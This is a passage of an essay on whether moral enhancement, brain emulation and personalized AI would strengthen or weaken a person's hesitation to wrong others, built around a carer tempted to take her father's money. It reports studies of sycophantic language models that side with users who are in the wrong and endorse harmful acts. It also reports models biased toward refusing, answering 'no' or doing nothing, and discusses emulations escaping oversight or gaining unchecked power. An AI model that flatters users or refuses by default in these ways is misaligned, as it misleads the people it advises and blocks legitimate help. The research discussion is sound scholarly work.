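In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) try to improve people's moral judgment without deciding in advance what those people should conclude. They build on a 1951 paper in which the philosopher John Rawls defined competent judges by their characteristics rather than their opinions. Schaefer and Savulescu's list of capacities includes logical competence, conceptual understanding, openness, empathy, knowledge of the facts and avoidance of bias. They think these capacities would help judges, jurors and members of ethics committees whichever moral theory is true.

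For example, a voter may believe that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that her favorite politician is mildly corrupt, and that her favorite shouldn't be punished. With better logic, she would see that these views can't all be true, and with openness, she would be willing to give one up. She would still have to choose which one.

Schaefer and Savulescu discuss Huck Finn as a problem for their proposal. With better logic and more openness, Huck might have dismissed his sympathy for Jim as favoritism towards a friend and reported him. They reply that the other capacities would have helped Huck. He could have learned that the racist claims behind slavery were false, and with more empathy he could have appreciated more fully what Jim would suffer. That is plausible for Huck, but enhancing the same capacities would do nothing for Caligula. By empathy they mean understanding what other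 people feel, without necessarily wanting to help them, and Caligula already understands his victims perfectly.

They also argue that consistency helps even if people choose at random which belief to drop, because they at least get rid of a combination that can't be true. But this may not make them right more often. Suppose exactly one of the voter's three views is false. If she drops one at random, there is a one in three chance that both remaining views are true, and a two in three chance that only one is. On average, two-thirds of her remaining views are true, the same share as before.

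People with something at stake probably don't choose at random anyway. The voter likes her politician, so she may decide that mild corruption is fine. Schaefer and Savulescu can reply that avoiding bias is meant to prevent this. They define bias as taking irrelevant factors into account. Because people disagree about what is relevant, they also offer a definition on which a factor must be irrelevant by the person's own standards. They admit that a thoroughgoing racist would not count as biased under that definition. Ruth could also use it to dismiss her unease. If she decided that the feeling came from her strict grandmother and had nothing to do with right and wrong, taking it into account would count as a bias, and ignoring it would make her a better judge by her own standards.

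### Is the reluctance a safeguard or a bias?

People may defend a hesitation only because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for this bias and apply it to objections to raising human intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change a trait in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If that seems bad too, they need to explain why the present level is about right, because only a few of a trait's many possible levels can be better than the levels just above and below them. A LessWrong entry, *reversal test*, gives the example that anyone who objects to longer lives should check whether they would welcome shorter ones.

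We can apply the test to Ruth's unease about touching her father's money. She also pays his bills from his account, so the unease sometimes makes her put off paying one. The table uses invented figures and assigns 1 unit of harm to each wrongful transfer.

| Strength of unease | Wrongful transfers | Delayed bills | Total harm if a delay does 0.2 units | Total harm if a delay does 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
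| Weaker | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Present | 5 | 2 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Stronger | 1 | 10 | 3 | 11 |

If delaying a bill does little harm, anyone who objects to weakening Ruth's unease should want to strengthen it. If a delay is as bad as a theft, perhaps because her father would run out of medicine, her present level of unease is better than more or less of it, and someone defending that level has a good answer. The reversal test therefore doesn't favor removing hesitations. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

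A defender of the present level could also object that any change is risky. Bostrom and Ord address this with their double reversal test. They imagine that a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a lasting gene therapy to compensate. Later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were originally unless they undo the therapy. If they would rather not undo it, higher intelligence was probably desirable from the start.

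Suppose, similarly, that a thyroid medicine makes Ruth more anxious about everything, including her father's account, and therapy permanently brings her unease back to its old level. When she stops taking the medicine, her unease will fall below that level unless she does something to restore it. If restoring it seems worthwhile, the old level had merits beyond being familiar. If not, it may have been too high.

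With a moral reluctance, though, the answer may depend on who is asked and when. Once Ruth's reluctance has weakened, she may see no reason to want it back, especially if she has just found a use for the money. Her father would probably want her to restore it. The fairest people to ask are those the reluctance protects, and if Ruth is to answer for herself, she should do so before the change.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue that before changing an evolved trait, people should explain why evolution has not already produced the supposed improvement. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, evolution may have favored something other than what people value, or it may have been unable to reach the better design. If none of these explanations fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and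 van der Merwe (2021) repeat the warning that changes to complex evolved systems often fail or backfire when people don't understand those systems well.

Someone might propose weakening the reluctance to steal when nobody is looking. If Yudkowsky is right, this reluctance evolved because thieves underestimated their chances of getting caught. An enhanced Ruth might estimate those chances accurately, so she may no longer need the reluctance to protect herself. But her father still needs her to have it. Because it evolved to benefit the thief rather than the victim, it may well be too weak to protect him, so the heuristic supports strengthening it.

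The reversal test and the evolutionary heuristic conflict when nobody can explain what a reluctance is for. The reversal test requires people who defend the reluctance to justify keeping it at its present level, while the heuristic requires people who want to change it to justify the change, much as Kass put the burden of proof on people who dismiss repugnance. Bostrom helped devise both, and they are compatible when an explanation exists, because a good evolutionary explanation is one way to answer the reversal test. Without one, a lot depends on where the reluctance came from. The heuristic gives some support to keeping a feeling that most humans share. It gives much less to keeping one that Ruth learned from her grandmother, though a rule passed down through many generations may have lasted for a reason.

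Ruth could look at when she feels uneasy instead of arguing about the burden of proof. If the feeling grows with the size of the transfer and disappears when she pays for her father's care, it seems to respond to harm. If it appears only when her brother is about to visit, it is mostly a fear of discovery. Even that fear protects her father for now, but it would stop doing so once an enhancement enabled her to hide the transfers.

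### What more evidence could settle

Agar and Drake disagree partly about facts. Researchers could raise people's empathy and test whether those people then made worse decisions, if everyone agreed on some clear cases of a worse decision. Harris also disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about a factual question, whether education can defeat racism without biological intervention.

Other disputes would remain after any experiment. Better data could show how much the antidepressant citalopram increases people's aversion to hurting a stranger and reduces their willingness to punish unfairness, but people could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether the drug had made anyone morally better. In the case of the parent who pays for MIT, everyone can likewise agree on the price of a vaccine and still disagree about how much more a parent may care about their own child than about other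 children.

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), a review, found no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make up morality, or on whether changing behavior is enough without changing a person's reasoning, insight or will. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022) found that writers still disagreed about what to enhance and what it means to enhance someone morally. Some of the debate has more recently turned to psychedelic drugs, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025), a plan for a review of the ethical arguments about them, also notes that moral improvement is hard to define when people disagree about right and wrong.

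Ruth's father would keep his money while the God Machine worked, whether or not it made her a better person. But he would care whether she would take the money if the machine broke down, and that depends on whether her motives had changed too.

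## Would an emulated person stay as careful as the original?

An exact copy of Ruth's brain would have her motives, including both her wish for her father's money and her unease about taking it. An emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind by copying the workings of their brain. Some AI safety researchers see emulations as a route to aligned AI. An emulation would start with human values, so its builders wouldn't have to describe them. But an emulated person would also keep any disposition to wrong other people, and might lose some of what restrains it.

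### Copying values instead of describing them

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a more intelligent mind can share the goals of a less intelligent one, because one could scan a person's brain and run a copy of it faster. The copy would still care about the person's family and projects, and probably about the person too. The writer half-seriously practices for becoming the more powerful copy by not squishing bugs.

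"Upload sufficiency" is the claim that copying a person is enough for alignment. The weak form is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, so an all-powerful emulation would protect that person. The strong form is that alignment can be near-perfect, even to the point where the emulation acts purely on the original's wishes. The author is confident of the weak form but thinks the strong form is roughly true of only some people.

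The weak form of "upload necessity" says that it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person without building it around an emulation of them. For example, an AI that learned someone's preferences by watching them might need an ever more detailed model of them, until the model amounted to an emulation. The strong form says that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation.

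These claims are about how an emulation treats its original. If weak sufficiency is true, an emulated Ruth would look after Ruth, but would look after Ruth's father only as well as Ruth does. The author accepts this limit and advocates aligning each AI to one person, not to "human values" in general. The author also concedes that an emulation would tend to drift from its original over time, so even Ruth might not be able to rely on it forever.

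### What a perfect copy would lose

A perfect copy of Ruth would at first be as uneasy as she is. But her caution also depends on her circumstances, and an emulation's circumstances would be different.

Suppose the emulated Ruth ran 10,000 times as fast as the original. The post warns that an emulation might go insane at that speed. Unlike a Ruth who only thought faster, she could also sleep faster, getting eight hours in about three seconds, so her resentment of her brother could still cool overnight. But if she waited a week, only a minute would pass outside, and if she asked her brother for advice and he took an hour to answer, she would wait more than a year. She would have plenty of time to reconsider, but there would be hardly any time for events or other people to change her mind.

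An emulation of Ruth might also lose the protection of fatigue. Ruth may close the form some evenings because she is too tired to finish it, while an emulation could start every evening from a saved, well-rested state. The emulation might not behave worse overall, since tired people may also find temptation harder to resist.

Copying a person could make their hesitation less protective, even if each copy hesitates as much as the original. Ruth backs out of three out of four of the transfers she has talked herself into. Suppose ten copies of her, in slightly different moods, each open the form, and any of them can make the transfer. If each is as hesitant as Ruth and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one makes the transfer and their father loses the money is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

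An emulation might also change itself. Michael Andregg, who runs the emulation company Eon Systems, promises in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a successful upload would be editable and would keep the person's moral intuitions. These promises conflict if the person can edit those intuitions. Ruth's unease can return the day after she talks herself out of it, but if an emulated Ruth deleted hers, it would stay gone unless someone restored it.

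Ruth also depends on other people. She wants her neighbors to think well of her, and she may need her brother's help when she is old. An emulation would not grow old, and it could create its own companions, as the simulated person in Christiano's proposal could, so it might care less about approval. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2012) reports that people with more power and more focus on themselves are less affected by social influence when they make ethical decisions. Resisting social influence would have helped Huck Finn, whose neighbors approved of slavery, but it would be bad for Ruth's father if only her brother were arguing for him.

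The first emulations would probably depend on others more than Ruth does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 powerful AI chips. Whoever owned the chips could switch the emulation off, so it might be very anxious to please them, even if they wanted it to harm people. Those people's safety would then also depend on the owner's hesitations about harming them.

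An emulation that controlled its own chips would have less reason to fear punishment, so if part of Ruth's unease was a fear of getting caught, that part might fade. The evolved reluctance to steal that Yudkowsky describes might last longer. It is uncertain whether that reluctance would survive years of impunity, but psychologists have studied how smaller amounts of power affect people.

### Does power change people?

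DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study power and moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity act more self-interestedly and people with a strong one act less self-interestedly. If this held for emulations, choosing to emulate people with a strong moral identity could avoid much of the danger.

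*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) is less encouraging. In its experiments, leaders decided how much money they and their followers would get. Some options paid the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders were more likely to choose these options if they had more followers or more discretion over the payments. The second experiment followed 240 people over time. Honest leaders started out less corrupt, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

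A later study, which Dolan (2018) describes in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, also linked high testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. An emulation would have no hormones unless its builders simulated them, so the builders would have to choose a testosterone level.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied the same two kinds of power. Leaders had either one or three followers, and either three or four ways to divide the money. Leaders with three followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way, and those with four options behaved more selfishly.

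Leaders could take more when given an extra option even if power hadn't changed them. Suppose a leader always takes as much as she can. If her three options pay her at most $15 (the figures here are invented) and the experimenters add a fourth that pays $20, she will take $20 without having become greedier. The effect of having more followers is harder to explain this way, because it appeared in how leaders reasoned as well as in what they took.

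Power may also reduce people's moral doubts without making them more selfish. *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) argues that feeling powerful makes people see less ambiguity in whether an act is right or wrong, and that this affects how severely they punish others. A powerful emulation might therefore be unselfish and still be too sure that the people it punished deserved it.

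*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review, concludes that power can change people profoundly but also frees them to express who they already are. The experiments support both conclusions. DeCelles's results suggest that power strengthens the effect of existing traits, while the honest leaders who became corrupt suggest that it can weaken a good trait. It would be risky to assume that an honest person will stay honest after emulation, especially since the leaders in Giurge's experiment had at most three followers. Nobody can test in a laboratory what happens to someone who runs thousands of times as fast as everyone else and can't be punished.

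### Faithful copies of dangerous people

Even if power changed nobody, some people would be dangerous to copy. An emulation of the Fred who is proud of hating Steve would hate Steve just as much, and a more accurate copy would not make Steve any safer.

Roger Dearnaley makes this objection in *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics. He thinks it is a dangerous mistake to assume that people are aligned with human values just because they have them. Joseph Stalin had human desires, but he did not want what was good for the people of Russia. If people were aligned with each other, they wouldn't need locks or police. In Dearnaley's view, a truly aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would want only what was best for the people it served, a standard that even good parents don't meet.

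Dearnaley therefore argues that uploading would not solve the alignment problem, and that aligned AI is the only solution to the dangers of uploading. Emulations could run faster, copy themselves and improve themselves, and they would compete with each other and with biological people. Someone who raised their IQ to 1,000 would be at the mercy of a Stalin who had raised his to 10,000. Dearnaley thinks only an aligned AI much smarter than any emulation could enforce the law among them.

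His standard for alignment is very high, and an emulation could fall far short of it without being a Stalin. He grants that most people have a conscience, and that rulers may be unrepresentative because ordinary people rarely become autocrats. But his argument does not depend on most people being wicked, because a few ruthless emulations could do enormous harm if they improved themselves faster than everyone else.

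Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, shares the worry about power. He fears that some people would do terrible things if they had the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Carefully choosing the first people to upload seems somewhat acceptable to him, but still frightening, because power might corrupt them or they might remain selfish after long reflection.

Dai also worries about philosophical mistakes. An emulated person might be unable or unwilling to work out what they ought to want, and might believe a persuasive but wrong argument. If the original person was a poor philosopher, a perfect copy would be too, and running it faster might only lead it to the wrong conclusion sooner.

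His third worry is that human values may not work in unfamiliar situations. A program that recognizes ordinary photographs can fail badly on unusual ones, and Dai suspects that people's moral feelings can fail in the same way. He imagines a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures live in another copy of the game? The player can't keep it running to be safe, because that could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

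Dai called moral reflection a safety mechanism, but a reader replied that reflection was the dangerous part and instincts were the safety check. For example, someone might reason from a grand theory that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while feeling instinctively that so much killing was wrong. Dai answered that people's instincts had formed in a narrow range of situations, but he agreed that reflection often goes wrong and suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other.

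Bennett similarly advises checking principles against sympathies, but an emulation might find this hard to do. If the emulated Ruth made ten copies of herself to see which would take the money and then deleted nine, she might feel nothing, because nothing like this has ever happened in Ruth's family. Her unease about her father's account would not help her recognize a wrong she had never had a chance to learn about.

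Although Dai has reservations about emulation, he has suggested that people emulated in a safe, familiar virtual environment, with others for company, could be safer than actual people, because nobody would manipulate them or rush them into situations they weren't ready for. This arrangement would avoid several of the changes that make an emulated person less careful, but it would give up much of the speed and power that make emulations attractive.

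### Could emulations keep each other honest?

Replying to readers, the uploading post's author proposed emulating more than ten people once the technology had proved safe, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some of the emulated people turned out to be sociopaths, the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

This reply is partly right, because a group can be much more careful than its members. If any one of ten copies of Ruth could approve a transfer alone, it would go through 94% of the time. If all ten had to approve and their decisions were independent, it would go through only about once in a million attempts. But copies of one person have the same grievances. If all ten had just heard that their brother was off on another holiday, they might all approve. In the worst case, requiring all ten to approve would protect their father no better than relying on a single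 copy.

Emulating different people would help if they made different mistakes. The author has suggested choosing the first few groups for their skill in philosophy. Dai objected that such people hold unusual views (many more of them are atheists, for instance), so the public might not accept them. They might also all find the same bad arguments convincing.

There may also be few emulations at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026, at 20,000 chips each, if people knew how to make them. Eleven of those 20 would be a majority. If one emulation got ten times as many chips as the others and could use them to run ten times as fast, it would have ten days to hide a theft for every day the others spent looking for it.

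And the emulations might restrain each other well without protecting anyone else. Each would have a reason to forbid attacks on emulations, because it could be the next victim. Ruth's father could not threaten any of them, so, like Steve under Carlsmith's balance of power, he would need some of the powerful to care about him.

The proposal is therefore most convincing if many different people are emulated at about the same time, run at similar speeds, and are accountable to biological people as well as to each other. Faithfully copying one good person's brain would not meet these conditions, because they apply to a whole society.

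### Imperfect copies

All this assumes a perfect copy, which is a long way off. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several fruit flies' brains, but as Mineault (2026) stresses in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, nobody has uploaded a fly. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), models built from such maps reproduce some behaviors of worms and some known circuits in flies. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

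The errors in an early human emulation would probably be concentrated in how it learns. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scientists understand fairly well how neurons respond from moment to moment, but not how experience changes them over hours and days. Most current models leave out these slower changes. Andregg's fly model, for example, can't form long-term memories. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, so an emulation with some errors might seem competent. But if its rules for learning were slightly wrong, its emotions and personality could change, much as they might in someone who had taken a drug for years.

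The post's examples of such drugs include benzodiazepines, the family that includes lorazepam. If lorazepam does make people more willing to harm others, as some of the experiments suggest, a small error in the wrong part of an emulation could have the same effect permanently. An error could also work like citalopram and make the emulation more reluctant to hurt people, and nobody would know in advance which effect it would have.

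The body matters too. Fred's nausea involves his stomach as well as his brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether an emulation must include the whole body. If Fred were emulated without a stomach, he might plan as well as before but never feel sick.

Builders could use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts of an emulation until it performed well or behaved like the original. But finding something that does a job is easier than finding how a particular brain does it. In a popular 2026 demonstration, a simulated fly brain appeared to play the video game *Beat Saber*. Mineault reports that its creator had trained it so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. He says that in some similar projects, most of the skill came from a flexible program trained on top of the fly's wiring.

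Training a copy to imitate Ruth would be safer than training it only to be competent, but the copy could still miss her hesitations because they rarely appear in her records. Suppose the records contain 1,000 bills she paid for her father and 20 occasions when she talked herself into transferring some of his money, and that on 15 of those occasions she closed the form without making the transfer. A copy that paid every bill correctly but made all 20 transfers would match her on 1,005 of 1,020 decisions, or 98.5%, while taking four times as much of her father's money as she did.

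Zanichelli and colleagues similarly point out that a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. If Ruth had never written about her unease, a model trained on her diary might invent it or leave it out.

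The uploading post suggests training the learning program on data from the person's brain as well as their behavior. Such data might record Ruth's unease even on evenings when she went ahead with the transfer. The post also advises training the program from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that a failed copy would probably not start out much smarter than the original. That would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to notice the failure, and testing how well the copy paid bills wouldn't reveal it. The builders would have to test what the copy did with the transfer form, and they wouldn't know to do that unless Ruth told them she had opened it.

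## What do personalized AI systems do to a user's doubts?

An AI system can act on Ruth's behalf without a copy of her brain. Personalized alignment means fitting a system's behavior to one user's values or preferences. A developer can do this using Ruth's past choices, her own account of what she values, or a rough model of her built from questionnaires. People already use such systems, so researchers can run experiments on them that they can't yet run on emulations. A flaw here is still a disposition to wrong other people, so a system amplifies Ruth's flaw if her father loses more money because she uses it.

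### How "I can't decide" becomes a preference

Many systems learn from choices. They offer people two options at a time and look for scores that would explain the answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that developers also use to learn which chatbot replies people prefer, the odds of choosing A over B depend on the difference between the scores:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = score of A − score of B.

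Suppose Ruth cares for her father, and every evening her AI assistant asks whether to pay her $50 from his account for that day's care. On Monday she answers A, "pay me". On Tuesday she answers B, "leave it". On Wednesday she can't decide. If the assistant accepts that as an answer, it doesn't pay her on Wednesday, and the total for the three evenings is $50. But if it offers only A and B, she may tap A to dismiss the question. The record then shows two A's and one B, which puts the log-odds that she prefers A at ln 2, or about 0.69. If the assistant now stops asking and does whatever she most probably prefers, it will pay her every evening. Over 30 evenings, with Ruth favoring A, favoring B and being undecided equally often, this assistant would make 30 payments, while one that accepted all three answers would make 10.

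Recording Wednesday as half a vote for each option would only partly solve the problem. The scores would be equal, so an assistant that broke ties by flipping a coin would make about 15 payments. When Ruth was undecided, she left the money where it was, but a record of only votes for A and B omits that.

A system can also lose a doubt by learning from what people say about their values. A system that followed Huck Finn's stated principles would have turned Jim in, while one that learned from his behavior would have seen him lie to protect Jim. Learning from choices can therefore preserve a hesitation that the person is ashamed of, but the system also has to record the times when the person does nothing. Ruth's bank statements, for example, would show the transfers she made but not the forms she closed without submitting.

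### Why people are undecided

Researchers who model preferences often assume that people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this assumption with 15 questions about which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could choose to flip a coin, while another 60 had to pick a patient.

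People who could flip a coin did so 275 times out of 930. They chose the more popular patient 581 times and the less popular one 74 times, so the popular patient got 89% of the votes when people chose. In the group that had to choose, the popular patient got 83%. That figure should have been about 77% if the undecided people had been indifferent. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, undecided people would have picked the popular patient about 71% of the time if they had been made to choose, so they leaned towards one patient even though they preferred not to decide.

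Letting people say they are undecided can change the result of a vote. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 people who choose X over Y by 10 votes to 6. When the same people have that option, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people abstain. If the abstentions are split equally, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

The paper models several possible reasons for indecision mathematically. In one model, people are undecided when the difference between the options is too small. If A is worth d more than B to someone, the answer A has a score of d, B has −d, and "undecided" has a fixed score λ. The chance of each answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If d and λ are both 1, the person answers A 47% of the time, B 6%, and "undecided" 47%.

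In the model, when this person is undecided but has to choose, they either think again until they reach a definite answer or pick at random. If they always think again, they choose A 88% of the time, as does someone with the same d who is never undecided. A developer therefore could not tell from any number of their forced choices which of them would rather not decide.

In other models, people are undecided because both options are bad, or because each option is better in some respects. The reason affects how an assistant should help. If Ruth thinks two brands of soup for her father are equally good, the assistant can pick one for her. If she is undecided about paying herself because stealing is wrong and so is her brother's idleness, it would do better to suggest a third option, such as asking him to pay for some of the care.

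Developers can train a system to express indecision, but it also has to do so in the right cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that extra training on human answers made language models express indecision more often, but still not reliably in the cases where people would be undecided. The paper suggests training models to match the whole spread of human answers to a case instead of a single correct one.

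### Changing one's mind

Ruth's answers on Monday and Tuesday raise a different problem, because both were definite. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) measured how often people give conflicting answers like these. Participants made 60 kidney decisions in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognize them.

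Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. People changed their answers more often if they found the case hard or took more factors into account. Those who took longer to answer also changed their answers somewhat more often, so carelessness doesn't explain all the changes.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict people's choices. They compared participants whose answers and apparent ways of deciding were both stable with participants who were unstable in both respects. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable participants. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. The individual models also tended to get worse over time for the unstable participants.

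A developer who wants accurate predictions therefore has a reason to treat changed answers as noise and average them out. That makes sense if the person was tired, but it would be a mistake if Ruth answered B on Tuesday because her father had just told her how worried he was about money. The developer can't tell from the choices alone which happened. About half of the participants came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions, which could mean that they were bored or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Even if Ruth's reasons on Tuesday were good, a system would still have to decide which answer to follow, because she had reasons for her Monday answer too.

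### Copies made from questionnaires

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about a person and is meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins in 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and money. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions, and the researchers compared them on 164 outcomes.

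Accuracy was measured mainly by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is 83% accurate. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 62.9% for random answers, 73.4% for the same language model with no information about the person, and 74.6% for the model with only basic facts such as age, income and politics. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model had only the basic facts, so the hundreds of extra answers helped a little in telling people apart. Results may depend on the method, since Peng and colleagues mention an earlier project that built twins from two-hour interviews and reported more success. Peng and Toubia (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, still describe the record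 as mixed.

Twins show some signs of being more rational than their originals. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among five ways twins distort human behavior, and found that twins' answers varied less than people's. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the underlying data, reports that twins reproduced most of the classic effects it tested but reversed the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it.

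This is weak evidence that a twin would lose Ruth's doubts. The twins resemble each other more than people do, but each could still be as undecided as its original. Avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy is an improvement, and a twin could avoid it while keeping a reluctance to steal. The more obvious problem is that a twin this inaccurate would reflect little about Ruth in particular. It would mostly predict what a woman of her age and income would do, which might protect her father if most such women would leave his money alone.

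Language models also have their own moral biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When saving more people or doing more good meant breaking a moral rule, the models were more inclined than the people to do nothing. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, unlike the people. The same biases appeared in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. These biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

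An AI system can therefore add hesitation as well as remove it, but a general preference for doing nothing is a poor safeguard because it would discourage Ruth from calling a doctor as well as from taking the money. The habit of answering "no" is worse, because she could get around it by rewording her question. An assistant that says no to "Should I pay myself?" might also say no to "Should I leave the money alone?" Newer models may not share these biases, but anyone who builds a copy of Ruth on top of a language model needs to check which of the copy's hesitations came from her.

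### Assistants that take the user's side

Ruth is more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to have one impersonate her. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the replies, and people like to hear that they are right. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto one's own work. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now out of date, so current ones may have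 different rates.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post for which the community had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what the writer had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or put things right. The table gives the average rating after a sycophantic reply minus the average after a critical one.

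| What participants did | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a warm or machine-like reply to an imagined dispute | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Read a reply they believed came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer style nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. People still rated these replies as better advice and were more willing to use the same source again.

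These experiments are the best evidence so far that an AI system can weaken a useful doubt in ordinary people, but they have two gaps. First, they had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and criticism might account for much of them. Second, nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats. Some participants may have blamed themselves too much, like the exhausted carer who thinks it selfish to take a day off, and would have benefited from a little reassurance. This is less of a concern in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already blamed the writer.

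People may be influenced by an AI's flattery even when they know about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but it did not reliably change how far they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The data don't rule out a small benefit from the warning, but Ruth could know that her assistant was flattering her and still feel better about the transfer.

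Flattery could also make Ruth less inclined to call her brother. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that agreed with people to a neutral one that offered several points of view and, in two of its studies, also to one that argued back. Over time, the agreeable AI made dealing with other people seem like more work. Ruth's brother was never easy to talk to, and he would seem worse compared with an assistant that always understood her.

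If he used the same assistant, it might tell him that he was right too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) presented 1,591 disputes from both sides. In 19% of them, a model instructed to be objective told each side that it was not at fault. With a strongly sycophantic persona, the figure rose to 63%. Sometimes neither side is at fault, but the disputes were the same, so the difference comes from the persona. The persona also affected accuracy on factual questions. In one set of tests, the model's final answers were correct 82% of the time with the objective persona, 60% with no special persona and 9% with the strongly sycophantic one. Developers can therefore reduce flattery considerably, if they are willing to sell an assistant that users like less.

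### Getting the user to reflect

Some designers ask people to think before a system learns from them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people taught a language model what they meant by "respectful" behavior in a simple game about picking apples. Another 9 people taught it how a self-driving car should behave in moral dilemmas. After participants commented on some examples, the model guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked whether these mattered. It then selected a case where its label was uncertain and asked about that.

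After the conversation, each participant labeled 50 new cases. The model predicted these labels 9–12% more accurately than a version that had seen similar examples without the reflective dialogue. The studies were small, and they measured how well the model matched people's judgments, not whether reflection had improved those judgments.

The method also responds to doubt during the conversation but leaves it out of the finished model's answers. If the model assigns a 51% probability to a user considering an act respectful and 49% to the opposite, its uncertainty score is 1 − |0.51 − 0.49| = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. During the conversation, a score that high triggers another question. But the finished model answers only yes or no, so it would simply label the act "respectful". An assistant trained this way could ask Ruth excellent questions about her father's money and then behave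 as if she had no doubts left.

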